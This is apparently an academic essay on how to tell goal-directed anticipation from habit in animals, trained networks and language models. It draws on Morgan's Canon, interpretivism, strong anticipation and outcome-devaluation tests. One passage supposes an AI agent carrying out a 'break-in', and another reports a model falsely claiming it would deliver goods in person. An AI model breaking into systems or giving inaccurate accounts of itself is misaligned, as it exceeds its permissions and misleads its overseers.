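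The rules also used only nearby information, while the goal hypotheses used the whole map. For example, the rules did not include "if the magenta balloon is to the left, go left". If the comparison had included such rules, the goal hypotheses might not have explained the magenta trip better.

Better rules bring a further problem, because a rule can be any program, including one that contains a general planner and a goal. A device description therefore never needs to be longer than the agent description by more than the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for computing time as well as length. But agents would face no such penalty for their planning, and nearly everything may then look like an agent, so they suggest squaring the agents' weights, to $2^{-2\ell}$, to compensate. The result thus depends partly on how the observer measures simplicity. Whether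 the simpler explanation should be preferred at all is a separate question.

### Some goal fits every system

The triangle had only four possible goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) removes this limit. The observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, and may credit it with beliefs about any imaginary environment and a goal in that environment. The system's behaviour need only give it the best possible chance of reaching the goal at least once.

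Every system meets this condition for some goal, since a goal that comes true whatever the system does would suit any system. For any system that never acts at random, there is also a goal and an environment for which no other behaviour would do as well. The observer can say that the system believes it has no chance of success unless it acts exactly as it does. This is a mathematical version of the lectern example. McGregor and colleagues describe the result as "in a sense" a no-go theorem, and as a challenge for anyone who, like Orseau and colleagues, wants to detect agents from behaviour.

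Weighting descriptions by length partly meets the challenge. The goal of following a given rule takes about as many bits to state as the rule itself, or more, so it has no advantage over the rule. But McGregor and colleagues say they do not offer a ranking of their own. Their framework shows which beliefs an observer may attribute without contradiction, but does not settle which are worth attributing. They suspect the answer involves limits on what a system can compute or remember.

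They also worked out how the attributed beliefs should change with experience, and found that these beliefs can be oddly far from the actual probabilities. Suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it enters room X, where action A brings a second success. If it fails, it enters room Y, where only action B brings success. It cannot tell the rooms apart. A system that wants to succeed at least once should always choose B, because in room X it has already succeeded. An observer who infers its beliefs from its actions would conclude that it is sure it is in room Y, although the probability of that is only 10 percent.

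An observer can generally infer a system's beliefs from its behaviour only by assuming its goals, and its goals only by assuming its beliefs. For example, a network that pushes a box into a dangerous corridor may believe the corridor is safe, or it may not need that box.

### A Go player that only reacts

Orseau and colleagues give an example that shows their method cannot detect whether a system searches ahead. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a *policy network* that proposes moves based on the current position. The full program also searched through possible continuations, but the policy network plays well without the search. Orseau and colleagues call it entirely reactive. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" takes a few words. The goal description is therefore the better one, although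 the network runs no search.

The policy network may still look ahead, since a reactive network can work out consequences while computing its move, as researchers have found by looking inside some game-playing networks. But the formula contains only inputs and outputs, so it gives the same score to any two networks with the same policy, whatever they represent.

The triangle is an even clearer case because it had no workings, and the experimenter could make it follow any sequence of moves. Yet the calculation gives a probability of about 0.999 that the triangle on its way to the magenta balloon is an agent. The goal seems to have been the experimenter's, which means the planning took place outside the object described as an agent. The same could be true of a network if the process that trained it found the good moves.

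A system may be using cached values even when the agent description predicts its behaviour best. Orseau and colleagues predicted a goal-seeker's moves by calculating the value of every move from every square and assuming that the goal-seeker usually picks the best one. A system trained for long enough with Q-learning could store those same values and make the same moves. The term "agent", as Orseau and colleagues use it, therefore covers some systems whose behaviour psychologists would call habitual.

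### Whether something inside has to match

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare two views of what it takes to have beliefs. *Interpretivism* (they write "interpretationism"), the view of Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and these states best explain that behaviour. *Representationalism*, the view of Fodor and Fred Dretske, also requires an internal state that represents what the system believes and plays the right part in causing what it does. An interpretivist could accept, based on how the Go policy network plays, that it wants to win, but a representationalist would need to examine its activations first.

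Interpretivism faces an empirical problem with language models, because a small change in the wording of a request can change a model's behaviour a good deal. This makes it hard to see the behaviour as serving one stable goal. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They sketch two replies. The first is that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own goals. The second is that one goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different behaviour. The second reply needs care, because almost any answer could count as an attempt to please somebody, and we can't use a goal that fits every answer to predict which one a model will give.

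Language models that carry out long programming tasks give interpretivists better evidence. These models split a job into parts, run tests and try again when a plan fails, so it is natural to say that they have beliefs about the code and want to finish the job. Goldstein and Levinstein list some doubts, including that the user supplies the goal and that the agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. The first doubt seems weak, since employees also get many of their goals from other people. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, but they expect representationalists to find it easier to settle, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states and much less behavioural evidence than they have for people.

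DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* argues that interpretivism ascribes too much. Someone taking the intentional stance would say that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess and that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to search the flat for dust. DeVita objects that these descriptions may explain the behaviour and still be inaccurate, since Deep Blue may only be processing data about positions. Words like "knows" and "wants" also suggest that the machine has the kind of psychology living things have.

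An interpretivist would answer that Deep Blue can both process data and know how to play chess, just as a person can both have firing neurons and know how to play chess. DeVita's objection works only if "knows" already refers to a particular kind of inner state, which is the point in dispute. The worry about listeners is harder to dismiss, because someone who hears that a network "remembered" a room will assume it kept some record of the room, even if the speaker meant only that it behaved as though it had.

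The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed speaking of *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires*, which a system has whenever its behaviour fits the description, with no further claim. DeVita finds these hollow because they would miss any rich internal states the system might have. DeVita instead proposes *cognitive graphs*, which replace "knows" with a diagram in which a query goes to a store of information and an answer comes out. The diagram adds a degree of certainty to represent something like belief, and a ranking of the possible answers to represent something like desire. This wording is more neutral, but DeVita leaves it to experimenters to find out whether anything in a real model corresponds to these parts, and until they do, a cognitive graph is also an interpretation of behaviour.

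DeVita's vacuum cleaner is a problem mainly for careless interpretivists. If the machine drives until it hits something and then turns, a short rule predicts its path better than a desire to find dust does, much as with the triangle that turned at walls. An interpretivist who compares the two descriptions has no reason to credit the machine with the desire. Comparing them doesn't help when a rule and a goal predict the behaviour equally well.

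## Whether the simpler explanation should win

When a rule and a goal predict the same behaviour equally well, many researchers choose the rule because it seems simpler. In animal psychology, this choice usually rests on Morgan's Canon, a principle that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan announced at a congress in 1892. It forbids explaining an action by a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one could explain it. According to *Morgan's Canon* (Steward, 2018), Morgan ranked instinct lowest, intelligence above it and reason highest. Intelligence here means roughly what psychologists now call associative learning, the forming of links between events, or between actions and their results. For example, Morgan watched his terrier learn to open a garden gate through many failed attempts. A visitor who had not seen those attempts might have thought the dog understood the gate.

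Later users of Morgan's Canon often dropped the conditions he attached to it. All three of his levels are mental, so the Canon gives no reason to prefer a description of neurons to a psychological one. It covers types of behaviour rather than single acts. It also stops applying once there is independent evidence that the animal uses the higher process. Curry (2023), in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, describes how Morgan used it against his colleague George Romanes, who thought dogs had a general idea of "good-for-eating". Morgan replied that a dog only needs to recognise particular things as good to eat. He knew of no evidence that a dog could think about the quality apart from the food.

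The lower explanation of the Sokoban network's detour is that it learned a rule that steers boxes away from such corridors, and the higher one is that it works out where the push leads. If researchers had already shown that the network works out consequences on other boards, Morgan's condition would apply and the Canon would no longer be a reason to prefer the lower explanation.

### The argument behind the Canon

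Written out as an argument, the Canon looks like this:

1. A lower process could produce the behaviour.
2. Lower processes are more probable than higher ones, or wrongly assuming a lower one does less harm.
3. So, without independent evidence of a higher process, we should assume the lower one.

The first premise is nearly always true if "could" is read loosely enough. Curry notes that a determined sceptic can interpret any observable behaviour without appealing to mental states, though some of these interpretations are absurdly elaborate. In 1892, Morgan asked whether a lower process could "fairly" explain the action. The qualifier helps a little, but he left readers to decide what is fair.

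In *Simple minds*, Heyes (2012) gives an example of a lower explanation that deserves to be taken seriously. Victoria Horner and colleagues let six chimpanzees choose between tokens of two colours. The first colour brought a piece of banana each for the chooser and a partner next door, and the second brought one only for the chooser. The chimpanzees picked the first colour more often, but showed no preference when nobody was next door. Horner and colleagues took this as evidence that chimpanzees are sensitive to the needs of others.

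Heyes noticed that the banana came wrapped in noisy paper. A chimpanzee hears the rustling just before she eats, so the sound could become a conditioned reinforcer, like the click that comes before a rabbit's food. The generous token, which fed both chimpanzees, produced the sound twice, while the other token produced it only once. With no partner there was no second rustle, which would explain why the preference for the generous token disappeared. Wrapping the partner's share in something silent would help distinguish this explanation from generosity, because the chooser could still see her partner eat.

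Heyes thinks researchers should consider associative learning as an explanation for every new case of intelligent behaviour. Experimenters have found it in mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish, and it contributes to complicated human decisions too. But she treats it as one candidate among others, not the default. The same approach seems right for trained networks. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to reward, so learned links and cached values are serious candidates for explaining the behaviour of any network trained that way. The Canon's conclusion doesn't follow from this without its second premise.

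### Are lower processes more probable?

Morgan argued for this from evolution. He held that any faculty may be stronger or weaker in one species than in another. From this he inferred that a species can have a lower faculty without a higher one but never the reverse, which would make lower faculties at least as common as higher ones. Heyes reports the philosopher Elliott Sober's objection that this doesn't follow, and that Morgan's own diagram had misled him. If any faculty can vary in either direction, a species could have the higher one without the lower.

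Even a correct inference would have given Morgan less than he needed. Suppose that 60 of 100 species can learn by association and that 20 of those 60 can also reason. All 20 reasoners show some clever behaviour, but only 10 of the other 40 do. Association is then three times as common as reason, yet two thirds of the species that show the behaviour can reason. (These could still produce this particular behaviour by association, which is a further question that the frequencies can't answer.)

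Other evolutionary arguments for the Canon are that reasoning may require a large brain that uses a lot of energy, and that it may evolve only where association falls well short. Heyes recounts the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick's reply that such considerations favour the lower explanation in some species and the higher one in others. The lower explanation is a poor default for a large-brained animal that lives in a complicated society and has close relatives that reason. Similarly, a network trained on a handful of Sokoban levels could do well with a few rules, while one trained on levels that each have a new layout of walls has more to gain from look-ahead. The probability of each process depends on the training, so a general ranking of processes cannot replace knowledge of that training.

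### Does the lower assumption do less harm?

Many psychologists would rather miss a real ability than report one that isn't there, and the usual statistical methods seem to support this preference. Andrews and Huss observe in *Assumptions in animal cognition research* that experimenters generally take the animal's lack of the ability as their *null hypothesis*, the claim they keep unless the data count strongly against it. Wrongly rejecting the null is a false positive, and wrongly keeping it is a false negative.

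Andrews and Huss (2014), in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, call the opposite of anthropomorphism *anthropectomy*, from the Greek for cutting out the human. They argue that a preference for false negatives can't justify preferring anthropectic errors to anthropomorphic ones, because which error counts as the false positive depends on which hypothesis the experimenter made the null. If the null were that the animal has the ability, wrongly denying the ability would be the false positive. Bausman and Halina (2018), in *Not Null Enough*, object more generally to calling a hypothesis "null" because it is simple and then accepting it until somebody refutes it. The design and mathematics of an experiment justify the special treatment of a real statistical null, but they are missing when researchers merely compare two theories.

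The harm also varies with the use somebody makes of the answer. Suppose a developer has to decide whether an AI agent's break-in was a habit or part of a plan, and that wrongly treating a plan as a habit would cost nine times as much as the reverse. If $p$ is the probability that it was a plan, preparing for a plan is the better choice when

$$9p > 1 - p,$$

that is, when $p$ exceeds 10 percent. The developer may still think a habit far more likely. Costs can justify a precaution, but they can't tell anyone which process was at work.

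Fitzpatrick would therefore replace the Canon with a rule he calls *evidentialism*. Under this rule, nobody should endorse one explanation of an animal's behaviour over another, whether higher or lower, unless the evidence favours it. When the evidence favours neither, we should suspend judgement and look for a test. Steward agrees, and the Canon seems to add only permission to stop looking. Stopping early matters when other work relies on the conclusion. For example, one theory of the purpose of *episodic memory* (memory for particular past events) in humans relies on the case against such memory in other animals. *Morgan's canon is not evidence* questions whether the Canon is a suitable foundation for such a theory.

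### The defenders' replies

Defenders of the Canon worry, with some reason, that people would see minds everywhere without it. When Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles and circles, viewers described pursuit, conflict and fear. The psychologist Justin Barrett suggests that evolution favoured such overreactions, since mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator may be fatal. The Canon may therefore counteract a known bias towards seeing minds.

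If a preference for simpler explanations is meant to offset a bias towards attributing human qualities, it should be as strong as that bias, but nobody knows how strong the bias is for a given animal or network. Some biases also have the opposite effect, and *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* lists human exceptionalism among the tendencies that lead people to withhold human qualities from other animals. Evidentialism already blocks the careless attributions that worry defenders of the preference, because a charming anecdote is rarely better evidence for reasoning than for association.

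Curry defends a milder reading of the Canon, on which Morgan wanted researchers to consider the lower explanations before accepting a higher one. Curry compares the Canon to a Quaker gun, a log that looks like a cannon and makes an advancing enemy hesitate without hurting anyone. Considering the lower explanations first is good advice, as Heyes's rustling paper shows, but it only gives us a reason to examine the rule about corridors, not to believe it. Curry concedes that Morgan sometimes used the Canon for more than this, as when he rejected Romanes's claims about dogs.

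### Several things that "simpler" can mean

Morgan rejected simplicity as a test of theories, so he would not have defended the Canon as a special case of a broader rule that science should prefer simple theories, though some people would. He thought higher explanations were often the simpler ones because they come so easily to us. Heyes, following Fitzpatrick, lists several kinds of simplicity that can conflict. One explanation may involve fewer causes, while another involves fewer repetitions of a process or less memory. Sober has shown that an explanation that appeals to beliefs about beliefs can have fewer free parameters (numbers a researcher adjusts to fit the data) than one that appeals to beliefs alone.

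One explanation of a trained network can be simpler than another in at least three ways. It can require fewer kinds of process, have a shorter description, or assume less about what training produced. For the same network, the explanation that is simplest by one of these measures may not be simplest by another.

Suppose a Sokoban network avoids 200 families of traps. On one account, it has a separate rule for each family. On the other, it has a few rules that suggest moves and a general procedure that works out what each push leads to. In this example, each trap rule takes 40 bits to describe, while the whole look-ahead account takes 1,500. Training had a 99 percent chance of producing each trap rule, independently of the others, and a 5 percent chance of producing the look-ahead procedure. All these figures are invented.

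| Measure | Separate rules | Look-ahead | Simpler account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of process | 1 | 2 | Separate rules |
| Length of description | 8,000 bits | 1,500 bits | Look-ahead |
| Chance that training produced it | $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$ | 0.05 | Separate rules |

With 400 families of traps, the chance of getting all the rules falls to about 0.018, and look-ahead wins on the last measure as well. With only 20 families, the rules take 800 bits and win on all three. The last measure is the most relevant because it concerns what is actually in the network, but our numbers for it are the least reliable. Rules that come from the same training are hardly independent, and nobody knows how often training produces look-ahead.

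Studies of real networks give little support to always choosing the shortest description or always choosing the lower process. Column addition has a much shorter description than a long list of arithmetical rules of thumb, yet Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found something like the list in the language models they examined. Bush and colleagues concluded that their Sokoban network plans, and if they are right, choosing the lower process would have been wrong. Both groups had to look inside the networks to reach these conclusions.

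### The same dispute about language models

People are more tempted to describe language models in psychological terms than they are with any animal, because the models talk. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this tendency "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Users credited even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, with understanding. Grammar may add to the effect, since a sentence like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" describes the program as a speaker. Freire and colleagues add that this does not make every psychological description of a model mistaken.

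In 2023, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues proposed that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. We could then use words such as "believes" and "wants" to predict what the character will do, as we do with a character in a novel, without claiming that they are literally true of the model. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* places a stronger version of this proposal, the *mere roleplay* view, between two rivals. The mere roleplay view is that psychological descriptions of language models are false but useful. The *mindless machines* view is that they are false and inappropriate. The *minimal cognitive agents* view is that some of them, chiefly those about beliefs and desires, may be true in a limited sense that comes in degrees.

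Shevlin's main objection to explaining a model's behaviour as mere roleplay is that roles usually have actors. An improviser's character sounds angry because the improviser intends to portray anger. If nothing in a model has intentions, something else must explain why we can predict its character so well. The model might stitch together patterns from human writing, much as players of a surrealist parlour game build a story when each sees only a fragment of what came before. Shevlin finds this plausible for early models, whose tone and personality varied, but less so for current assistants, which keep a consistent character while they search the web and take in new information. However, consistency is weak evidence about the mechanism, because training could have produced a steady character through either many habits or a few lasting goals.

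Shevlin's own preference, the minimal agents view, helps more with belief than with anticipation. He points out that people with aphantasia, who report little or no mental imagery, still do well at tasks such as rotating an object in the mind. We say that they manage without imagery, rather than that they have an unusual kind of it, because the word "imagery" refers partly to how a person does the task. Imagery is therefore what Shevlin calls a deep concept, and anticipation probably is too.

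### Two ways of explaining the mind away

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two common strategies for debunking claims about the minds of language models. The *robustness strategy* argues from a model's failures. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that the student memorised the answers. Similarly, a model that solves a familiar puzzle but fails on a slight variation probably lacks the general ability. Testing the Sokoban network on unfamiliar traps follows this strategy.

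Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have other causes. Language models often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", but they receive text in chunks called tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and have no direct access to the letters. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash, and a surgeon then says "that boy is my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave this answer even to altered versions which stated that the mother had died instead. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", though Noah built the Ark.

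These replies are fair as long as they don't become a general excuse. The explanation of the strawberry error passes this test because it predicts that a model should count better when spaces separate the letters. Saying after every blunder that the network failed to see the trap that time would be an excuse, because it predicts nothing.

The *etiological strategy* appeals to the origin of a model's behaviour, either its training or the way it computes its output. In one version, this origin rules out a mental explanation. Emily Bender and colleagues argued that a language model can't take account of what its reader is thinking, since nothing in its training involved exchanging thoughts with anyone. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model may learn to represent a reader's state of mind because doing so helps it predict text, and that it is difficult to show that it hasn't.

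In the other version, the history makes a mental explanation unnecessary. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that this works only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the debunking explanation is the better one. "It only multiplies matrices" fails the first condition, as does "she only has firing neurons", because accepting either account of the mechanism doesn't require rejecting a mental explanation.

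They also recommend attributing undemanding states such as beliefs to language models unless something defeats the attribution, partly because people so readily do this already. This reverses Morgan's default, and Fitzpatrick's objection applies to it equally. If the evidence favours neither explanation, a widespread habit of talking about models this way shouldn't decide the matter, especially for a word like "anticipates", which concerns how a model works.

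### "It only predicts the next word"

The debunking argument most relevant to anticipation is that a language model only predicts the next word and therefore does not anticipate. The premise needs qualifying, because developers also train current models on people's ratings of their answers. But a model does produce text one token at a time, and for simplicity we can treat each token as a word.

The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, that *nothing which produces text by predicting the next word has a present state that stands for a later word and affects the present word because it does*. People rarely state this premise, and the arithmetic of prediction gives no support for it. The probability of any text of $n$ words is the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it:

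$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

The description "predicts the next word" fits every source of text, including a novelist who has known the ending for years. Suppose a writer has written "She took" and decides what the woman took before writing another word, choosing an umbrella with probability 0.6, a coat with 0.3 and a hat with 0.1. The next word is then "an" with probability 0.6 and "a" with 0.4, and after "a" the probability of "coat" is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. A program that stored only these next-word probabilities and chose one word at a time would produce the same sentences equally often. Both fit the description, but the writer has the umbrella in mind when writing "an", while the program has nothing that stands for it.

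The debunking explanation and the mental one don't compete here. The debunking explanation identifies what the developers rewarded, which was predicting words, much as the survival of eggs explains why geese roll them back. It doesn't identify the mechanism that the training produced. Grzankowski and colleagues complain that explanations of this kind are uninformative, and this one is, because it fits whatever the model writes and so doesn't predict any particular sentence.

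A deflationist can repair the argument by claiming that the model predicts the next word from surface patterns alone, without representing anything that comes later. This explanation does compete with anticipation, and it may be true of some models or some sentences. But it needs evidence about how the model works, beyond the fact that it predicts words.

Training does offer a good rival explanation for what models report about themselves. Shevlin argues that because human writing is full of references to inner states, we should expect a model trained on it to claim such states whether or not it has them. In one of his examples, Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business, and Claude wrote that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A model's report that it chose "umbrella" before writing "an" is weak evidence of anticipation, because people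 often describe their own writing that way and the model learned from their descriptions.

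## What anticipation is and which behaviour shows it

*Anticipation* means having an internal state that represents a particular future outcome and affects present action because it represents that outcome. A writer who has an umbrella in mind while writing "an" is a clear example. The outcome doesn't have to occur. A network that leaves a box alone because it represents the box getting stuck has anticipated something that never happens.

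The words "stands for" rule out a good deal. Dark clouds carry information about rain, and so does the state of a dog's eyes when it looks up at them. Suppose the dog runs to its kennel. If it runs because it expects to get wet, it should stay put on days when it is already under a roof. If it has only learned to run when the sky is dark, it should run on those days too. A state stands for an outcome only if the system uses it as information about that outcome. As with the Sokoban corridor, the evidence for such use is that behaviour changes when the outcome changes or stops mattering, while the cue stays the same. (The system must have had a chance to learn of the change.)

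A cached value also relates to the future, since an action's past results are a guide to its future ones. But a value of 10 is the same whether it came from food, water or an escape from danger, so it doesn't represent any one of them.

Prediction is broader than anticipation. *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* distinguishes the two because a prediction can concern the present, as when the brain infers what it should be sensing now. Look-ahead, or working out the consequences of possible actions before choosing one, is narrower than anticipation. For example, a commuter may think of the office on reaching the station every morning without working out any consequences.

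### Behaviour that is only well timed

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen gave an influential definition of an anticipatory system. *On strong anticipation* (Stepp and Turvey, 2009) summarises it as a system that has a model predicting its own behaviour and its future inputs, and that adjusts its current behaviour to those predictions. Riegler, in *The Role of Anticipation in Cognition*, calls this the standard definition and rejects it, partly because some animals show anticipatory behaviour although we would not credit them with a model of themselves. This is a fair objection to requiring a self-model, since a network that represents a stuck box and acts on that representation is anticipating whether or not it has a model of itself.

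Daniel Dubois proposed that a system can also anticipate without any model. He called anticipation from a model *weak* and anticipation that arises from the system's own dynamics *strong*, which may seem the wrong way round. Stepp and Turvey develop the strong kind. On their definition, one system anticipates another if it keeps running ahead of it, and they illustrate this with two lasers. The transmitter's brightness $x$ depends on its own output a time $\tau$ earlier, because its light travels round a delay loop. The receiver gets the transmitter's light at once, and its brightness is $y$:

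$$\frac{dx(t)}{dt} = -a\,x(t) - b\sin x(t-\tau), \qquad \frac{dy(t)}{dt} = -a\,y(t) - b\sin x(t).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. To see why the receiver runs ahead, write the first equation for the later time $t+\tau$. Its last term becomes $-b\sin x(t)$, the same as in the second equation. The gap $d(t) = y(t) - x(t+\tau)$ therefore obeys

$$\frac{dd(t)}{dt} = -a\,d(t),$$

and shrinks towards zero. Before long the receiver does now what the transmitter will do a time $\tau$ later, even though the transmitter's light fluctuates chaotically. There is no foresight in this. The signal that will drive the transmitter is still travelling round the loop, and the receiver gets it first, like a viewer whose neighbour watches the same match on a delayed feed.

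The receiver's state matches the transmitter's future exactly, but nothing uses it as information about that future. If someone connected the receiver to a shutter so that it closed just before each bright pulse, the shutter would go on closing after the pulses had become harmless, because it responds only to an early cue. Such couplings can still be useful. *Anticipation from sensation* describes a robot arm that uses one to track a moving target despite delays in its feedback.

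Some flowers open shortly before dawn. Like other living things, they keep time with chemical cycles. In fruit flies, for example, a gene leads cells to make a protein that blocks the gene until the protein breaks down and the cycle starts again. Daylight keeps such cycles in step with the sun, so a flower that opens whenever its cycle reaches a certain point will be open at sunrise.

The philosopher William Bechtel argues that clocks like this represent the time of day because they keep an organism's behaviour on schedule even in darkness. Stepp, Chemero and Turvey (2011), in *Philosophy for the Rest of Cognitive Science*, reply that the rhythms often fade in constant darkness, gradually or abruptly. They reproduced both kinds of fading by simulating an oscillator driven by a second, regular one, and they see no need for a representation. Their simulation shows that coupling could be enough,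 but it doesn't show that real clocks work this way.

We can decide whether the flower anticipates dawn without settling the dispute. Even if Bechtel is right, the clock represents only the current time. We could test for anticipation by making sunrise irrelevant to the flower, perhaps by giving it insects that visit only at noon. The flower would presumably keep opening before dawn until selection changed its descendants. Opening in a dark cupboard would prove little, because a person who expected the sun to rise would also be fooled on the first morning.

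A baseball fielder is harder to classify. The fielder could work out where the ball will land from its speed and direction, but there is a rule that does not require this. If the fielder is already at the landing point, and the ball meets no air resistance, the tangent of the angle $\theta$ at which the fielder looks up at the ball grows at a constant rate:

$$\tan\theta = \frac{\tfrac{g}{2}\,t\,(T-t)}{v\,(T-t)} = \frac{g}{2v}\,t.$$

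Here $t$ is the time since the hit, $T$ the time of landing, $v$ the ball's horizontal speed and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The numerator is the ball's height and the denominator its horizontal distance from the fielder. With $v = 15$ metres per second, $T = 4$ seconds and $g$ rounded to 10, the ball lands 60 metres away, and the tangent is about 0.33, 0.67 and 1 after one, two and three seconds. For a fielder standing at 70 metres, the tangent is 0.27, 0.5 and 0.6, so the ball's apparent rise slows. At 50 metres, the rise speeds up. The fielder can therefore reach the landing place by running forward when the rise slows and back when it speeds up, so that it stays steady.

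Stepp and Turvey count this as strong anticipation. A fielder who only follows the rule has a state for how fast the ball appears to be rising but none for where it will land, and so doesn't anticipate the landing place. If the floodlights failed mid-flight, this fielder would have nothing to guide the run, whereas one who had worked out the landing place could keep running towards it. Real fielders may do some of each. They may also anticipate the catch, even if they don't anticipate where it will happen, since they usually have their gloves ready as they run.

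### One maze and two changes

Most cases that matter for trained systems involve choosing between actions, and small changes to the world can then distinguish between the candidates. For example, a maze might have two corridors leading from its start. The left one leads to a red room with 10 units of reward, and the right one to a blue room with 4. Three learners have explored the maze thoroughly, and all now go left.

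The cached-value learner has stored 10 for going left at the start and 4 for going right. The look-ahead learner has stored single steps, such as "the left corridor leads to the red room", and the reward in each room. It chains the steps together when it has to choose.

Between these two is a learner that uses a *successor representation*, a record of which places it can expect to visit after each action. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, mention it as a way to approximate planning with less computation. For action $a$ in place $s$, the expected number of later visits to place $s'$ is

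$$M(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-1}\,\mathbf{1}(s_k = s')\;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(s_k = s')$ is 1 if the learner is in $s'$ after $k$ steps and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ makes distant visits count for less. (It can be 1 here, because every trip ends after two steps.) The learner multiplies the expected visits by the reward $R(s')$ in each place and adds them up:

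$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s,a,s')\,R(s').$$

For going left at the start, $M$ is 1 for the red room and 0 for the blue one, so the value is $1 \times 10 + 0 \times 4 = 10$. Going right has a value of 4.

The experimenter then empties the red room and carries each learner straight into it, so that the learner finds the reward gone without walking down the corridor. Back at the start, the cached-value learner still has its stored values of 10 for left and 4 for right, so it goes left. The successor learner multiplies its expected visit to the red room by the new reward of 0, compares the result with 4, and goes right. The look-ahead learner traces the left route to an empty room and also goes right.

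In a fresh run, the rewards are 10 and 4 again, but the experimenter swaps the rooms, so the left corridor now leads to the blue room. Each learner learns this by walking the corridors from their entrances, never from the start. The cached-value learner revises its values inside the corridors, but not the ones at the start, and goes left. The successor learner also corrects only its records for the corridors. Its record for the start still has the left route ending in the red room, which gives $1 \times 10$, so it goes left too. The look-ahead learner combines the old step from the start to the corridor with the new step from the corridor to the room. It gets 4 for left and 10 for right, and goes right.

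| Learner | Values at the start after the red room is emptied | Choice | Values at the start after the rooms are swapped | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached value | left 10, right 4 | left | left 10, right 4 | left |
| Successor representation | left 0, right 4 | right | left 10, right 4 | left |
| Look-ahead | left 0, right 4 | right | left 4, right 10 | right |

The successor learner anticipates without looking ahead. Its expectation of the red room represents a particular outcome, and it changes its choice when that outcome loses its value. After the rooms are swapped, it goes left because it wrongly expects the red room there, but this still counts as anticipation. Emptying the room therefore tests whether a learner anticipates, and swapping the rooms tests whether it looks ahead.

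Learners that combine look-ahead with cached values make these tests harder to interpret. Suppose a learner looks one step ahead to the entrance of each corridor and then relies on the value cached there. It passes the swap test because it has already revised the corridor values, but it fails when the experimenter empties the red room because the value at the entrance of the left corridor is still 10. Failing that test therefore rules out only look-ahead that reaches as far as the reward. A cached-value learner could also pass both tests if it mentally replayed routes through the maze between the change and the choice, working out the consequences and storing the result before it had to choose.

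A trained network with fixed weights will go left in both tests, however it computed that choice, unless its current input or its activations carry information about the change.

Psychologists have long used a version of the first test, called *outcome devaluation*, on rats. A rat learns to press two levers, each of which gives pellets of a different flavour. The experimenter then makes one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers, and lets the rat press the levers while neither gives any food. A rat that presses for a particular pellet should now prefer the lever for the other flavour. The test uses two levers because a rat that merely felt unwell would press both less. Akam and colleagues report that rats and other subjects pass this test early in training but may fail it after long practice. So a rat may anticipate the pellet in its first week but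 not a month later, with no visible change in how it presses the lever.

The same can happen in a network. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent built from two recurrent networks. Training pushed one network towards simple default behaviour, which the other could override. The agent learned to walk to whichever of two goals a cue indicated, though one goal came up more often. When the experimenters removed the overriding network, the agent ignored the cue and always walked to the more frequent goal. Testing it only on trials with that goal would not have revealed the problem.

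### The two-step task and its imitators

The *two-step task* gives an experimenter hundreds of informative choices per person, whereas outcome devaluation gives only one or two per animal. On each trial a person chooses between actions A and B. Action A usually leads to state *a* and B to state *b*, but on 30 percent of trials the destinations are swapped. In either state the person makes a second choice, which may bring a reward, and the chances of reward drift slowly over time.

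The revealing trials are those on which a rare transition ends in a reward. Suppose both states have a value of 0.5 when someone chooses A, lands in *b* and gets a reward worth 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of *b* rises to 0.75. A planner knows how the actions lead to the states, and calculates

$$Q(A) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.575, \qquad Q(B) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.675.$$

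The planner switches to B, which is more likely to lead back to *b*. A simple cached-value learner credits the action it took, so its value for A rises to 0.75 while B stays at 0.5, and it repeats A. The standard sign of planning is that a reward makes people more likely to repeat their first choice after a common transition and less likely after a rare one. In a cached-value learner, a reward makes repetition more likely after either kind of transition.

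People typically show a mixture of the two patterns, though they don't seem to gain much by planning. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated learners that planned to different degrees and found that more planning brought no more reward at any of the settings they tried. Akam and colleagues had already found the same for the settings that suited each learner best, with planners rewarded on 55.7 percent of trials and cached-value learners on 55.8 percent.

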